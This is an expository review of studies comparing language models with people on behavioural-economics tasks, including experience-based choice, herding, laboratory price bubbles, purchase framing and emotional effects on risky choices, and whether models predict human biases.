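| Always 0 | −1, but 10 in 10% of rounds | 28 | 16 / 14 | 33 / 49 | 10 |
| 6 in half the rounds, otherwise 0 | 8 in the same rounds as A pays, otherwise 0 | 91 | 96 / 67 | 77 / 59 | 75 |
| 6 in half the rounds, otherwise 0 | 9 in the rounds when A pays 0, otherwise 0 | 65 | 61 / 50 | 53 / 51 | 50 |

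In the first two tasks, people and both models usually chose the option with the lower average payoff, as if the rare −10 or 10 hardly mattered. People often do this when they learn odds from experience, but they tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds. In the last two tasks, B had the higher average payoff, and both people and models chose it more often when it never paid less than A. These are the two average errors that the models shared with people.

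The models and people made very different choices from round to round. After B paid −10, the models mostly avoided it in the next round and then went back to it, as if the loss had never happened. People were most willing to choose B three rounds after the loss and then gradually became more wary of it. Horowitz and Plonsky relate people's behavior to earlier evidence that they search for patterns in results even when there are none.

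Surprises also made people switch options, sometimes to one that had just done badly. When people had chosen A and saw that B would have paid −10, they switched to B 58% of the time, compared with 48% after seeing that B would have paid 1. Neither model did this. The simple rule matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and the type of prompt, but only 67% of people's.

The average can mislead even where a model seems less biased than people. In the second task, GPT-4o mini chose the better option 49% of the time in ordinary conversation, compared with 28% for people. But 92% of its choices were consistent with switching options whenever the last payoff wasn't positive. Option A always paid 0 and option B usually paid −1, so the model was mostly alternating between them.

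Listing all the results so far in each prompt helped in some cases. Gemini 1.5 Flash then chose B 96% of the time in the third task, and it kept improving over the 100 rounds. But the models had to answer with a single letter, which left them no room to work out averages, and both were cheap models from 2024. Letting a model think before it answers may change its choices. *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* reports that doing so made models behave more like people in a related task, where players repeatedly choose between trying an uncertain option and staying with one that has paid well.

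## Herding and price bubbles in laboratory markets

In a market, unlike in the forecasting tasks above, one trader's mistake can change the prices that others see, so mistakes may cancel out or reinforce one another. Economists worry especially that people follow the crowd and bid far more for an asset than it is worth. Researchers have looked for both habits by repeating well-known laboratory experiments with language models in place of people.

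### When it makes sense to follow others

Herding means ignoring your own information and doing what earlier traders did. Whether this is a mistake depends on how the price moves.

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and traders act one at a time. Each trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' law, each signal pointing to 100 multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 7/3, and each signal pointing to 0 multiplies them by 3/7.

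If the price always stays at 50 and the first two traders buy, the third can infer that both had good signals. If the third trader's own signal is bad, the odds that the asset is valuable are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3. The asset is then worth 70 on average, so the trader should buy anyway. Everyone who comes later should also buy, whatever their own signals, so their trades no longer reveal those signals. Economists call this an information cascade. If the asset is worthless, there is still a 9% chance that the first two signals are both good and everyone buys.

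Herding doesn't require any bias. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that model agents will eventually herd if they use Bayes' law to learn from one another's actions in a certain way. Herding among models is therefore not enough to show that they inherited a human error.

A price that responds to trades can remove the reason to herd. If a dealer knows that every trader has a signal, two purchases raise the price to about 84. A third trader with a bad signal values the asset at only 70, so they should sell rather than follow the crowd. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains that cascades don't form in such a market because prices reflect earlier trades. Cascades can still form if trading is costly, because traders stop acting on information worth less than the cost of a trade.

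### Models in place of finance professionals

Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published in 2009. In the original, 32 finance professionals in London traded in four groups of eight. In each round, everyone decided what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. A computer then chose one person to trade, gave them a signal and carried out their decision. Everyone saw the trade and the new price. Buyers earned the asset's value minus the price, and sellers earned the price minus the value.

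In one version, the dealer knew that every trader had a signal, so traders always did best to follow their own signals. In the other, the dealer thought there was only a 15% chance that the asset's value had changed from 50, and that trades would be random if it hadn't. Traders with a signal knew that the value had changed. A purchase therefore multiplied the dealer's odds that the asset was worth 100 by about 1.17, but multiplied an informed trader's odds by about 2.26. After several purchases, the asset could be worth more than its price even to a trader with a bad signal, so herding was the best choice.

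Hansen and Lee gave similar instructions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of decisions of each kind:

| Decision | People, informed dealer | Models, informed dealer | People, uncertain dealer | Models, uncertain dealer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on a good signal, sell on a bad one | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
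| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Don't trade whatever the signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of both signals | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The models relied on their private information more than the professionals did, and they never herded in either version. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI in trading could lead to fewer bubbles.

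The professionals didn't herd much either. The original study did not report exactly how often they herded, so Hansen and Lee estimated it by simulation. With an informed dealer, the professionals herded in about 5% of decisions and traded against the crowd regardless of their signal in about 9%. The models also traded against the crowd in about 9% of decisions, and the two Claude models did so in about 18%. The models were therefore no better than the professionals at avoiding the mistake of trading against the crowd.

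The models' explanations suggest a cause. Many valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and at 30 after a bad one, as if nobody had traded before them. Once purchases pushed the price above 70, an agent that reasoned this way would sell regardless of its signal. One agent bought at 15.52 after a bad signal because it valued the asset at 30. But the price already reflected earlier sales, and adding the bad signal lowered the asset's expected value to about 7. Llama 3 rarely gave this kind of explanation, and it followed its signals in 98% of its decisions with an informed dealer. Hansen and Lee caution that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its decision.

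The same habit explains the 97.4% in the table, which is less impressive than it looks. When the dealer was uncertain, the price stayed near 50, so an agent that valued the asset at either 70 or 30 always followed its signal. Hansen and Lee call this rational, but it wasn't always the most profitable choice. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and a sale. Claude 3.7 decided to sell if its signal was bad, although even then the asset would have been worth 83 on average.

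Herding would have been the best choice in 37% of the models' decisions with an uncertain dealer, but the models never herded. It would have been the best choice in about 40% of the professionals' decisions, and they herded in about 4%.

### Changing the instructions and the colours

Hansen and Lee then told the models whenever following the herd was best. With an uncertain dealer, herding was now best in 82% of decisions, and the models herded in 47%. Nova Pro still never herded. The average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

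More profit for each trader didn't always mean more accurate prices. Hansen and Lee simulated longer markets in which traders made each kind of decision as often as the models had. In simulations based on models that had received no advice on herding, prices usually moved towards the asset's true value. With the advice, prices typically got there faster, but misleading signals occasionally started a cascade that left the price almost 100 away from the true value. The simulation assumed that traders wouldn't change their behaviour over time.

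Some models showed a human tendency to treat green as good and red as bad when the researchers changed the colours of the signals, which had been white for good and blue for bad. Using green for good and red for bad made little difference on average. When red meant good and green meant bad, however, Claude 3.5 did the opposite of what its signals implied every time. Llama 3 sometimes bought after either signal, and its explanations treated green as encouraging even though the instructions said it was bad news. Claude 3.7 gave similar results with either set of colours, and Nova Pro remained mostly rational.

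The association between green and good news surely comes from human writing, but people may not make the same mistake. Hansen and Lee expect people to react similarly but didn't test this. It would be surprising if finance professionals got every decision wrong after reading that red meant good. Claude 3.5 may have inherited the association from people but lacked their ability to set it aside.

The models made nearly the same decisions whether each unit of currency paid a million pounds or nothing. With an informed dealer, models told to act like a typical human driven partly by greed and fear followed both signals in 90% of decisions, compared with 59% for models told to be rational.

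These models ignored other traders' actions, but models may still follow opinions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, reports that in the Fin-Bias experiment, models copied analysts' ratings when the prompt included them. According to the survey, nobody has tested whether the tendency to ignore other traders or the tendency to copy analysts is stronger in live markets.

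### An asset worth 14

A bubble is a period when an asset trades far above its fundamental value, which is what its future payments are worth. Bubbles are hard to identify in real markets because nobody knows those payments in advance. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the payments themselves.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used an asset that pays a dividend of either 0.40 or 1.00 each period, with equal probability, while cash earns 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back each share for 14. The average dividend is 0.70, which is also what 14 in cash earns in a period, so the fundamental value is 14 throughout. People often create large bubbles in such markets even though they have all this information.

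The researchers ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market, and compared them with 19 human markets. The table shows how far prices typically were from 14 (the square root of the average squared difference) and how closely their path correlated with the average human price:

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 | Correlation with human prices |
|---|---|---|
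| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | −0.40 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | −0.11 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | 0.49 |
| People (average price) | 20.7 | – |

Even GPT-3.5, the least accurate model, stayed much closer to the fundamental value of 14 than people did. Henning and colleagues classify GPT-3.5, Grok-2 and Mistral Large as most like people because their prices rose above 14, but these bubbles were small, and GPT-3.5's never burst. Gemini 1.5 Pro instead underpriced the asset, though its price later recovered.

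The researchers also put four copies of each model into the same market. In two of three such markets, the price stayed near 14. In the third, a noticeable bubble formed, though it was smaller than the bubbles that usually form among human traders.

Henning and colleagues found less variety in trading strategy among models than among people, which fits the narrow spread of models' answers in economic games. They inferred this from the agents' similar final wealth. However, when the price is always 14, shares and cash have the same expected return, so traders with quite different strategies will finish with similar wealth. The similar wealth may therefore reflect the stable prices more than the strategies.

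### A market where forecasts set the price

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied a market in which optimism can nearly confirm itself. (Three of the team also wrote the study of variation in economic games and household spending described earlier.) They repeated an experiment from 2008 in which six participants forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%. A computer sets the price:

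price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The market price is the price at which the expected return on the asset equals the interest rate. The fundamental value is 60, because 60 in the bank earns 3 per period, the same as the asset's expected dividend. If all six participants forecast 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60. If they all forecast 100, the price is 103/1.05, or about 98.

Participants earned up to 1,300 points per period for an accurate forecast and nothing if they were wrong by 7 or more. If all six had kept forecasting 100, they would have been wrong by only about 2 and earned about 1,200 points each, although the asset would have cost 63% more than its fundamental value. They knew the dividend and interest rate, and that higher forecasts increased demand, but they did not know the formula.

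The formula pulls the price only weakly back towards 60. If everyone forecast the last price they had seen, the gap between the price and 60 would shrink by about 5% per period and take about 14 periods to halve. If they expected a recent rise to continue, the price could keep rising. The only firm limit was a maximum forecast of 1,000, which participants learned about only if they tried to exceed it.

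### Which models formed bubbles

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in markets with five copies of itself. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. The table compares some of the models with people:

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average price | Average peak | Periods to reach peak | Periods to fall by half |
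|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 204 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 255 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 425 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 430 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 100% | 145 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 187 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 76 | 95 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 60 | 60 | – | – |

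GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at or very near 60. Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 every time. Seven other models, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, never formed a bubble, but most of their agents made systematic forecasting errors. The remaining five formed bubbles.

Saxena and colleagues consider Qwen3-14B the most humanlike model. It matched the human markets fairly well on average price, peak and volatility, and much better than a theory in which everyone forecasts perfectly did. But its bubbles grew more than twice as fast as the human ones and took longer to burst. The human figures are imprecise because they come from only six markets.

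The models that formed bubbles had middling scores on tests of mathematics and science and tended to extrapolate trends aggressively. Weaker models usually extrapolated too cautiously to start a bubble, while the strongest usually worked out that the asset was worth 60. If this is right, models can become more human-like and then less so as they improve, so a comparison of only two models could show either trend.

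Saxena and colleagues tested part of this explanation with Qwen3-14B, which can answer with or without reasoning first. Bubbles formed in all 20 markets where it reasoned first and in none of the 40 where it didn't. When they told the non-reasoning version to look for accelerating trends, bubbles formed in 52% of markets. Qwen's bubbles therefore seem to depend on fitting steep curves to past prices, which it could do without having learned anything from excited investors.

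### Mixed markets

Saxena and colleagues also ran 50 markets with six different models in each. Only two of the six, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, formed bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves, but a bubble formed in 52% of the mixed markets. In 30% the price was stable throughout, and in the other 18% it fluctuated without a bubble. Some markets stayed fairly calm for 25 periods before a bubble formed.

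The price rose well above 657, so the two models that usually forecast 60, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, must have changed their behaviour. If they had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen above about 657, even if the other four models had forecast the maximum of 1,000.

To study this change, the researchers put either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models first forecast the fundamental value of 60 and then began to follow the trend. GPT-5 Mini made this shift gradually and earned an average of 320 points per period, less than the Qwen agents' 406. Gemini described in its explanations how the other agents were probably forecasting, and based its own forecasts on that. It earned an average of 536 points, while the Qwen agents in its markets earned 388.

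Following the trend was sensible for both models. Suppose five agents always forecast 100. If the sixth forecasts 60, the price is about 92, so the sixth agent is wrong by 32 and earns nothing. Its best forecast is about 97.7, which makes the price 97.7. Forecasting a price far above the fundamental value can therefore be a profitable response to other agents' errors, and a researcher who looked only at the forecast could mistake it for an inherited bias.

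One way to tell a trend-following bias from a sensible response to other traders is to change the other traders. Gemini 3 Flash forecast 60 among copies of itself and followed trends only when others did, as an agent without the bias should. Qwen3-14B is harder to judge because once its copies began to follow a trend, each had a reason to continue. But 75% of its agents made systematic forecasting errors, as did 69% of the people, so the agents were not just responding well to one another. Gemini's response was also far from perfect, since a forecaster who fully understood the Qwen agents would have earned close to 1,300 points.

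Gemini's success also made the market less stable. Compared with markets of six Qwen agents, bubbles grew and burst faster when Gemini took part and more slowly when GPT-5 Mini did.

### Had the models read about the experiment?

The experiment dates from 2008, so its results could be in the models' training text. Saxena and colleagues searched the models' explanations for words that would suggest they recognized the experiment, such as the name of the original study's lead author. They also showed each model the instructions and asked it to name the experiment and state its main result and the height of the bubbles.

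o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 identified the experiment and its main result, and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified only the result. The other ten models showed no sign of recognizing the experiment. No model guessed that the bubbles had reached nearly 1,000, and most guesses were between 100 and 300. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes mentioned the price formula, which was not in its instructions. The formula gave it an advantage over Qwen3-14B, so its higher earnings may reflect knowledge of the experiment as well as better reasoning.

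Saxena and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the experiment doesn't explain their main results. This is convincing for Qwen3-14B, which formed human-like bubbles without any sign of recognising the experiment. It is less certain for the three models that stayed near 60, since all of them recognised at least the main result. But the fact that people formed bubbles doesn't imply that a model should forecast 60, and o3, which showed the most signs of familiarity with the experiment, formed a bubble every time.

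### Why the studies disagree

Henning and colleagues found small bubbles or none, while some of the models that Saxena and colleagues tested pushed prices to 15 times the fundamental value. The two studies had no models in common, and their markets rewarded different behaviour. Henning and colleagues told traders that every share would be worth 14 at the end and warned them about paying more, so anyone who overpaid risked a loss. Saxena and colleagues' market had no final payment, and participants earned points for predicting the price, whether or not that price made sense. Someone who insisted on the fundamental value could therefore earn nothing there, even though the same strategy could do well in Henning and colleagues' market.

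In Hansen and Lee's experiment, a dealer set the price by Bayes' law, so optimistic traders could not set it directly, and agents had to learn from one another's trades. A model could do well in this experiment and still form a bubble in the forecasting market.

The information that agents have also matters. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between withdrawing money from an investment fund and leaving it there. Withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a loss, so for a fund of middling strength it is best to withdraw if others will and to stay if they won't, and neither choice is an error in itself. When all the agents knew the fund's exact strength, they formed different expectations of one another and only some withdrew, even though they were copies of the same model with identical prompts. When each agent had a slightly inaccurate private estimate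 instead, they formed similar expectations and mostly withdrew or stayed as the theory predicted.

Using different models doesn't guarantee variety either, because some may stop trading. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, ran markets with five agents from each of three model families. Adding an explanation to an announcement of layoffs raised the share of trading opportunities that the Mistral agents took from 14% to 75%. Their share of the orders in that round rose from 17.5% to 57%, although they were only a third of the traders.

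## Whether matching errors come from the same process

Several models answer the gift questions as most people do, preferring a sure gain of 500 to an even chance of winning 1,000, but an even chance of losing 1,000 to a sure loss of 500. A model could reach these answers by valuing gains and losses as people seem to, or it could have learned from psychology papers that these are the usual answers. The two explanations imply different answers once the sure amounts change. If felt value grows like a square root, a person should switch to the gamble when the sure gain falls below 250, and to the sure loss when that loss falls below 250. A model that only repeats the usual answers would not be expected to switch at that point.

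To learn what causes the errors, researchers can vary the question and compare how people's and models' answers change, or measure something that comes before the choice, such as a belief. This matters because the models in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment shared people's average errors but chose quite differently from round to round. Some causes may also exist only in models, such as copying from studies of bias, which Yechiam and Tarabeih describe.

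### A treat or a routine purchase

In September 2026, Sun and colleagues tested models against a theory of human choice that Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Giacomo Lanzani and Andrei Shleifer had published the same year. On this theory, a shopper first works out what kind of purchase they are making by recalling similar ones. Jam in an organic farm shop resembles past treats, while jam in a convenience store resembles past routine purchases. The category then changes how much attention the shopper pays to quality (q) and price (p). The value of a jar is

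α_Q q − α_P p

where α_Q and α_P are the weights on quality and price. Suppose a fancy jar costs $4 more than a standard one and scores 20 points higher for quality. With weights of 0.1 on quality and 1 on price, the extra quality is worth 2 and the extra cost counts as 4, so the shopper buys the standard jar. If the farm shop changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, the extra quality is worth 4 and the extra cost counts as 3.2, so the shopper buys the fancy one.

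A model could make the same switch without changing either weight. It might add a bonus of 3 to anything fancy in the farm shop, which would also be enough to make it choose the fancy jar. To tell these processes apart, we can raise the price of the fancy jar by another dollar. If the weights have changed, this lowers the jar's relative value by 0.8 in the farm shop and by 1 in the convenience store. If the model only adds a bonus, the price increase lowers the value by 1 in both.

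Sun and colleagues applied this idea to 100 products, each with five versions of increasing price and quality. They paired neighbouring versions, showed each pair in both orders and asked which one the shopper should choose. Before the question came a neutral sentence or one of five kinds of cue, each with a version that presented the purchase as a treat and a version that presented it as a routine need. For a chef's knife, the cues were roughly these:

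| Kind of cue | Treat | Routine need |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curious about knives and considering an upgrade | Replacing a worn knife without overpaying |
| Shop | Specialist page with staff picks | Marketplace page sorted by price |
| Payment | Birthday gift card | Ordinary bank account |
| Justification | Small reward after a demanding project | No special reason for a treat |
| Focus | What the knife would be like to use | Completing the purchase and comparing trade-offs |

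This gave 8,800 questions. In a price sweep, the researchers kept the descriptions fixed and multiplied the more expensive product's price by each of ten factors between 1 and 2, which added 88,000 questions. In a quality sweep, they kept the prices fixed and used five slightly better or worse descriptions of the more expensive product, which added 44,000. The total is about 140,000 questions per model.

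All 12 models recommended the more expensive product more often when the purchase was a treat than when it was routine, as the theory predicts for people. The average model did so more than twice as often. The justification cue had the largest effect and the payment cue the smallest. With a neutral sentence, the models' choices were much closer to their choices for treats than to those for routine purchases, so most of the difference came from the models recommending the more expensive product less often for routine purchases.

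The sweeps gave a different result. For each sweep, Sun and colleagues fitted an equation of the form

score gap = a × treat + b × log ratio + c × treat × log ratio + controls

The score gap measures how strongly the model's internal scores favour the more expensive product, and "treat" is 1 for a treat cue and 0 for a routine one. The log ratio measures how much more expensive or better that product is. A bonus for any fancy product would affect only a. The human pattern requires c to be positive in both sweeps, because a treat should make a higher price less off-putting and higher quality more attractive.

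Ten of the models had usable scores, which gives 50 combinations of model and cue. Only 26% of these showed the human pattern for both price and quality, while 12% showed the opposite pattern for both and 62% showed the human pattern for just one. If the direction of each change were random, about 25% would match on both, so 26% is very weak support for the theory. The models' choices did respond sensibly to price and quality, though. Doubling the relative price made them choose the more expensive product 15 percentage points less often on average, and doubling the relative quality made them choose it 44 points more often.

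No model showed the human pattern with every cue. The shop cue produced the pattern in six of the ten models, but the reason-for-shopping cue produced it in none, even though that cue's routine version mentions not wanting to overpay.

The test is stricter than the theory, which predicts only that a treat raises the weight on quality relative to price. A cue that made a model 10% more sensitive to price and 50% more sensitive to quality would have that effect, but Sun and colleagues would count it among the 62%. Some of the 62% may also come from cues that made a model more decisive overall, which would increase both sensitivities.

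The comparison also depends on the theory being right about people. Sun and colleagues took their predictions from the theory and earlier studies, and no human participants answered the same questions. If people don't reliably change both weights either, the results show that models differ from the theory, which is less interesting than a difference from people. Shleifer helped develop the theory and run the test.

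A third difficulty is that the models were advising someone else. A shopper who mentions wanting a treat is telling the assistant about their tastes, so recommending the better knife may be good advice rather than an error. Sun and colleagues suggest that such guesses about the user might explain why the frontier models in their sample were the most sensitive to context.

Other attempts to fit human theories to models have had similar problems. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory described how Gemma 2 9B valued gambles with three possible outcomes. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted one formula to the choices of both people and models in a risky task. The models treated likely events as more likely than they were, and unlikely events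 as less likely, to a greater degree than people did.

### Sorting purchases into categories

The evidence better supported the theory's first step, in which the shopper works out what kind of purchase they are making. Sun and colleagues tested it in three ways on seven Gemma and Qwen models.

The researchers first put eight example purchases before a neutral question about a different product. The examples included cues but no choices, so the models had no decisions to copy. The models chose the more expensive product 49% of the time when all eight examples were routine purchases and 74% of the time when all eight were treats. According to the theory, recent treats make a shopper more likely to see the next purchase as a treat.

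The second test used products that already belong clearly to one category. A cue should do little to make dish soap seem like a treat or watercolour paints seem like a chore. As expected, the cues had the largest effect on products in between. This could also happen if a cue only added a bonus, because a bonus changes few choices when the model already strongly prefers one option.

The third test uses the internal scores to deal with that problem. A fixed bonus would move the scores by the same amount in every question, but the cues moved them less when the model had been more certain under the neutral wording. The models therefore seem to do something like sorting purchases into categories. As Sun and colleagues point out, other processes could produce the same results, and eight examples in a prompt are only loosely comparable to a person's memories.

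According to the theory, people are sensitive to context partly because their attention is limited. If models had the same limit, more capable models should be less sensitive, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. Among the Qwen 3 models, the two largest were less sensitive than the two smallest, and reasoning before answering did not reduce the effect.

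### Pleasant pictures and risky choices

Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, measured beliefs and choices separately. Eight GPT models chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock paid $10 with a probability of 75% and a bad one with a probability of 25%. The type was fixed for six rounds, so the model could learn it from the results. After k gains in n rounds, Bayes' law gives the probability that the stock is good as

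1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k))

If this probability is p, the stock's average payoff is 10p − 5. It beats the bond only when p is above 0.8. One gain in one round gives p = 0.75, so a model that maximizes average payoff should still buy the bond. Two gains in two rounds give p = 0.9, so it should buy the stock.

Before each choice, the model saw a picture, such as a successful marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and described the memories it brought to mind. The instructions said the picture had nothing to do with the investment. After the choice, the model was told how the stock had done and estimated the probability that the stock was good.

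Pleasant pictures made the models buy the stock more often. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups by how pleasant human volunteers found them, and each step up raised the share of stock choices by 1.68 percentage points. The headline effect of 16.8 points is ten times that, although only nine steps separate the lowest and highest groups. The raw share rose from a little under 40% to about 52%. The probabilities the models stated rose by only 0.03 points per step and stayed close to the correct ones.

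The pictures widened or narrowed a gap that already existed between the models' beliefs and their choices. A model that always maximised its average payoff would buy the stock in about 21% of rounds, but these models bought it in 46%. A large gap remained when Zheng removed the pictures, and also when the prompt told the models to base the choice only on their stated probability.

We might explain a similar effect in people by mood. Zheng proposes that the picture affects the models through the text it leads them to write. A model that had described happier memories was more likely to buy the stock, even when the picture was the same. Once Zheng accounted for the tone of these descriptions, the picture itself had no clear effect. This is a correlation, but it fits how language models work, since cheerful text earlier in a conversation can change which word is likely to come next.

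The order of the questions also mattered. In the main experiment, the model made its choice soon after seeing the picture, but was asked for the probability only after it had also seen the stock's result. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture, the picture had a small effect on that answer too. Part of the contrast between beliefs and choices may therefore arise because the probability question came later in the conversation.

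Zheng also trained copies of GPT-4o mini on invented restaurant reviews. The copy trained on favourable reviews bought the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the copy trained on unfavourable ones. With invented financial news, the figures were 59% and 34%. Earlier research on people suggests that experiences mostly influence decisions of the same kind, so a good meal shouldn't make someone more willing to buy a stock.

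The pictures had less effect on the GPT-5 models. By contrast, *Sparks of Rationality* found that reasoning models maximised expected gains by default but reproduced the human effects of emotion more faithfully than other models did. That study induced emotions by prompting the models or altering their internal activity, whereas Zheng told the models to ignore the pictures. A model may be good at both following an emotional instruction and ignoring an irrelevant picture.

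### When attention reduces demand

People tend to buy shares that are suddenly in the news. Garcia (2026), in *Too Smart to be Human*, reports the opposite in a simulated market, where buying fell by 45% when shares went viral. The simulated investors also showed no disposition effect, the human tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Garcia attributes this to training text containing more advice about how to invest than descriptions of how people actually invest.

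The set-up offers simpler explanations. *GLEES Implementation Details*, an appendix to what appears to be the same experiment, describes 96 investors, each with one of six personalities, played by two small GPT models over 252 periods. One personality had instructions to avoid viral stocks, and another had instructions to avoid AMC and GameStop, the two companies that went viral. Investors with these personalities were following instructions when they refused to buy.

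The most relevant personality, which followed the crowd and feared missing out, hardly changed its buying. When investors with this personality decided to hold, they cited higher trading costs in 61% of their explanations, so cost may have offset some of the attraction of a popular share. In this experiment, viral attention didn't produce the usual human response in these models, but that doesn't establish that good financial advice in the training text was the reason.

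The evidence that language models lack the disposition effect is stronger. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro on invented financial scenarios and also found almost no disposition effect.

Attention could still influence models through training. CFA Institute (2026) suggests that models may make more confident and optimistic forecasts about large firms because more has been written about those firms. People may also prefer large, familiar firms, but often because they can't follow thousands of companies. A model and a person could then buy the same famous share for different reasons, even though they react in opposite ways to a burst of attention in the prompt.

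### Predicting an error and making it

A model that can predict a human error does not necessarily make the same error. A psychologist can predict that most people will get the Linda problem wrong and still rank its statements correctly, and a model trained on text from a mixture of writers could do the same.

In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) gave six classic problems to 1,648 people through a chatbot. Three tested framing and three tested status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. Models then answered in the role of each participant, using the person's demographic details and earlier conversation. The table compares the size of the biases after a simple conversation. It uses Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two percentages. An h of 0.46 could mean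 a rise from 39% to 61%, and an h of 2.78 could mean a rise from 1% to 99%.

| Problem | People | GPT-4.1, told it was a participant | GPT-4.1, told to be highly biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of a risky choice | 0.21 | 1.77 | 0.69 |
| Framing of a distance | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| Framing of a travel goal | 0.23 | 2.22 | 0.35 |
| Status quo in a budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 2.78 |
| Status quo in an investment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2.77 |
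| Status quo in a job offer | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

GPT-4.1 usually predicted the right kind of bias but greatly exaggerated it, so it seems to have learned the direction of these biases but not their size. Asking it for more bias weakened two of the framing effects and created a huge status quo effect in the investment problem, where people showed almost none.

The model was also poor at predicting individuals. Including the earlier conversation raised its accuracy on the travel problem from 47% to 63%, but accuracy barely changed when Pilli and Nallur then replaced the participants' replies with random text. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned something about each person.

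People were clearly biased in 6 of 12 cases (six problems, each after a simple or a complex conversation), so always predicting bias would be right half the time. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted whether people would be biased in 75% of cases, and GPT-5, the newer model, in only 33%, although 12 cases are too few for a firm ranking.

Pilli and Nallur also gave two models the problems without asking them to play a participant. GPT-4.1's own answers matched the human pattern of bias in 75% of cases, the same rate as its predictions. GPT-4.1 mini's own answers matched it in 33% of cases, and its predictions in 83%. The smaller model could therefore predict where people would be biased much better than its own answers would suggest.

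These results differ from an earlier finding by Ryan Liu and colleagues. In 2024, they reported that models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus overestimated how rational people are, because the models' predictions about gambles followed expected value too closely. People make a similar mistake when they interpret one another's choices. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found a different error: GPT-4o and o1-mini predicted that people would be more cautious in lotteries than they were.

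Familiarity may explain some of the disagreement. Pilli and Nallur used famous problems, and a model trained on text about them can reproduce the choices people usually make. With an unfamiliar gamble, it may calculate the average payoff instead. It can do either without reasoning as people do.

### Do people add an error that models lack?

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers a general explanation of why models and people differ in economic games. The account starts from bounded rationality, the idea that people use shortcuts because they can't do all the calculations that standard theory requires. Teo writes

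human choice = standard choice + δ

model choice = standard choice

where δ is the correction that describes people's departure from the theory. A model doesn't need the shortcuts, Teo argues, because it can retrieve solutions from the textbooks in its training data. In the ultimatum game, for example, standard theory tells a responder to accept any positive offer. People often reject offers below about 30%, while Gemma 7B accepted essentially any positive offer.

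Teo expects models to make almost no errors in well-known games, but to make errors of their own in new games, where they have no solution to retrieve. Reasoning models can work solutions out, but their limits are computing power and the length of text they can handle, rather than human memory and attention.

Teo's survey of earlier research contains a counterexample. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is one of the best-known games in economics. Each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the standard choice is never to cooperate. According to one of the studies surveyed, people cooperated 37% of the time and GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, which put GPT-3.5 further from the standard choice than people were.

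The gift questions are a harder problem for the account, because three of the four large models that Bini and colleagues tested always made the usual human reversal. The questions involve individual decisions rather than games, but Teo applies the same explanation to framing and prospect theory, and the correct principle is in many textbooks. Teo answers a similar objection by saying that a model prompted to act like a biased person is only retrieving examples of biased people. That reply doesn't cover these answers, because the prompts didn't ask for human behaviour.

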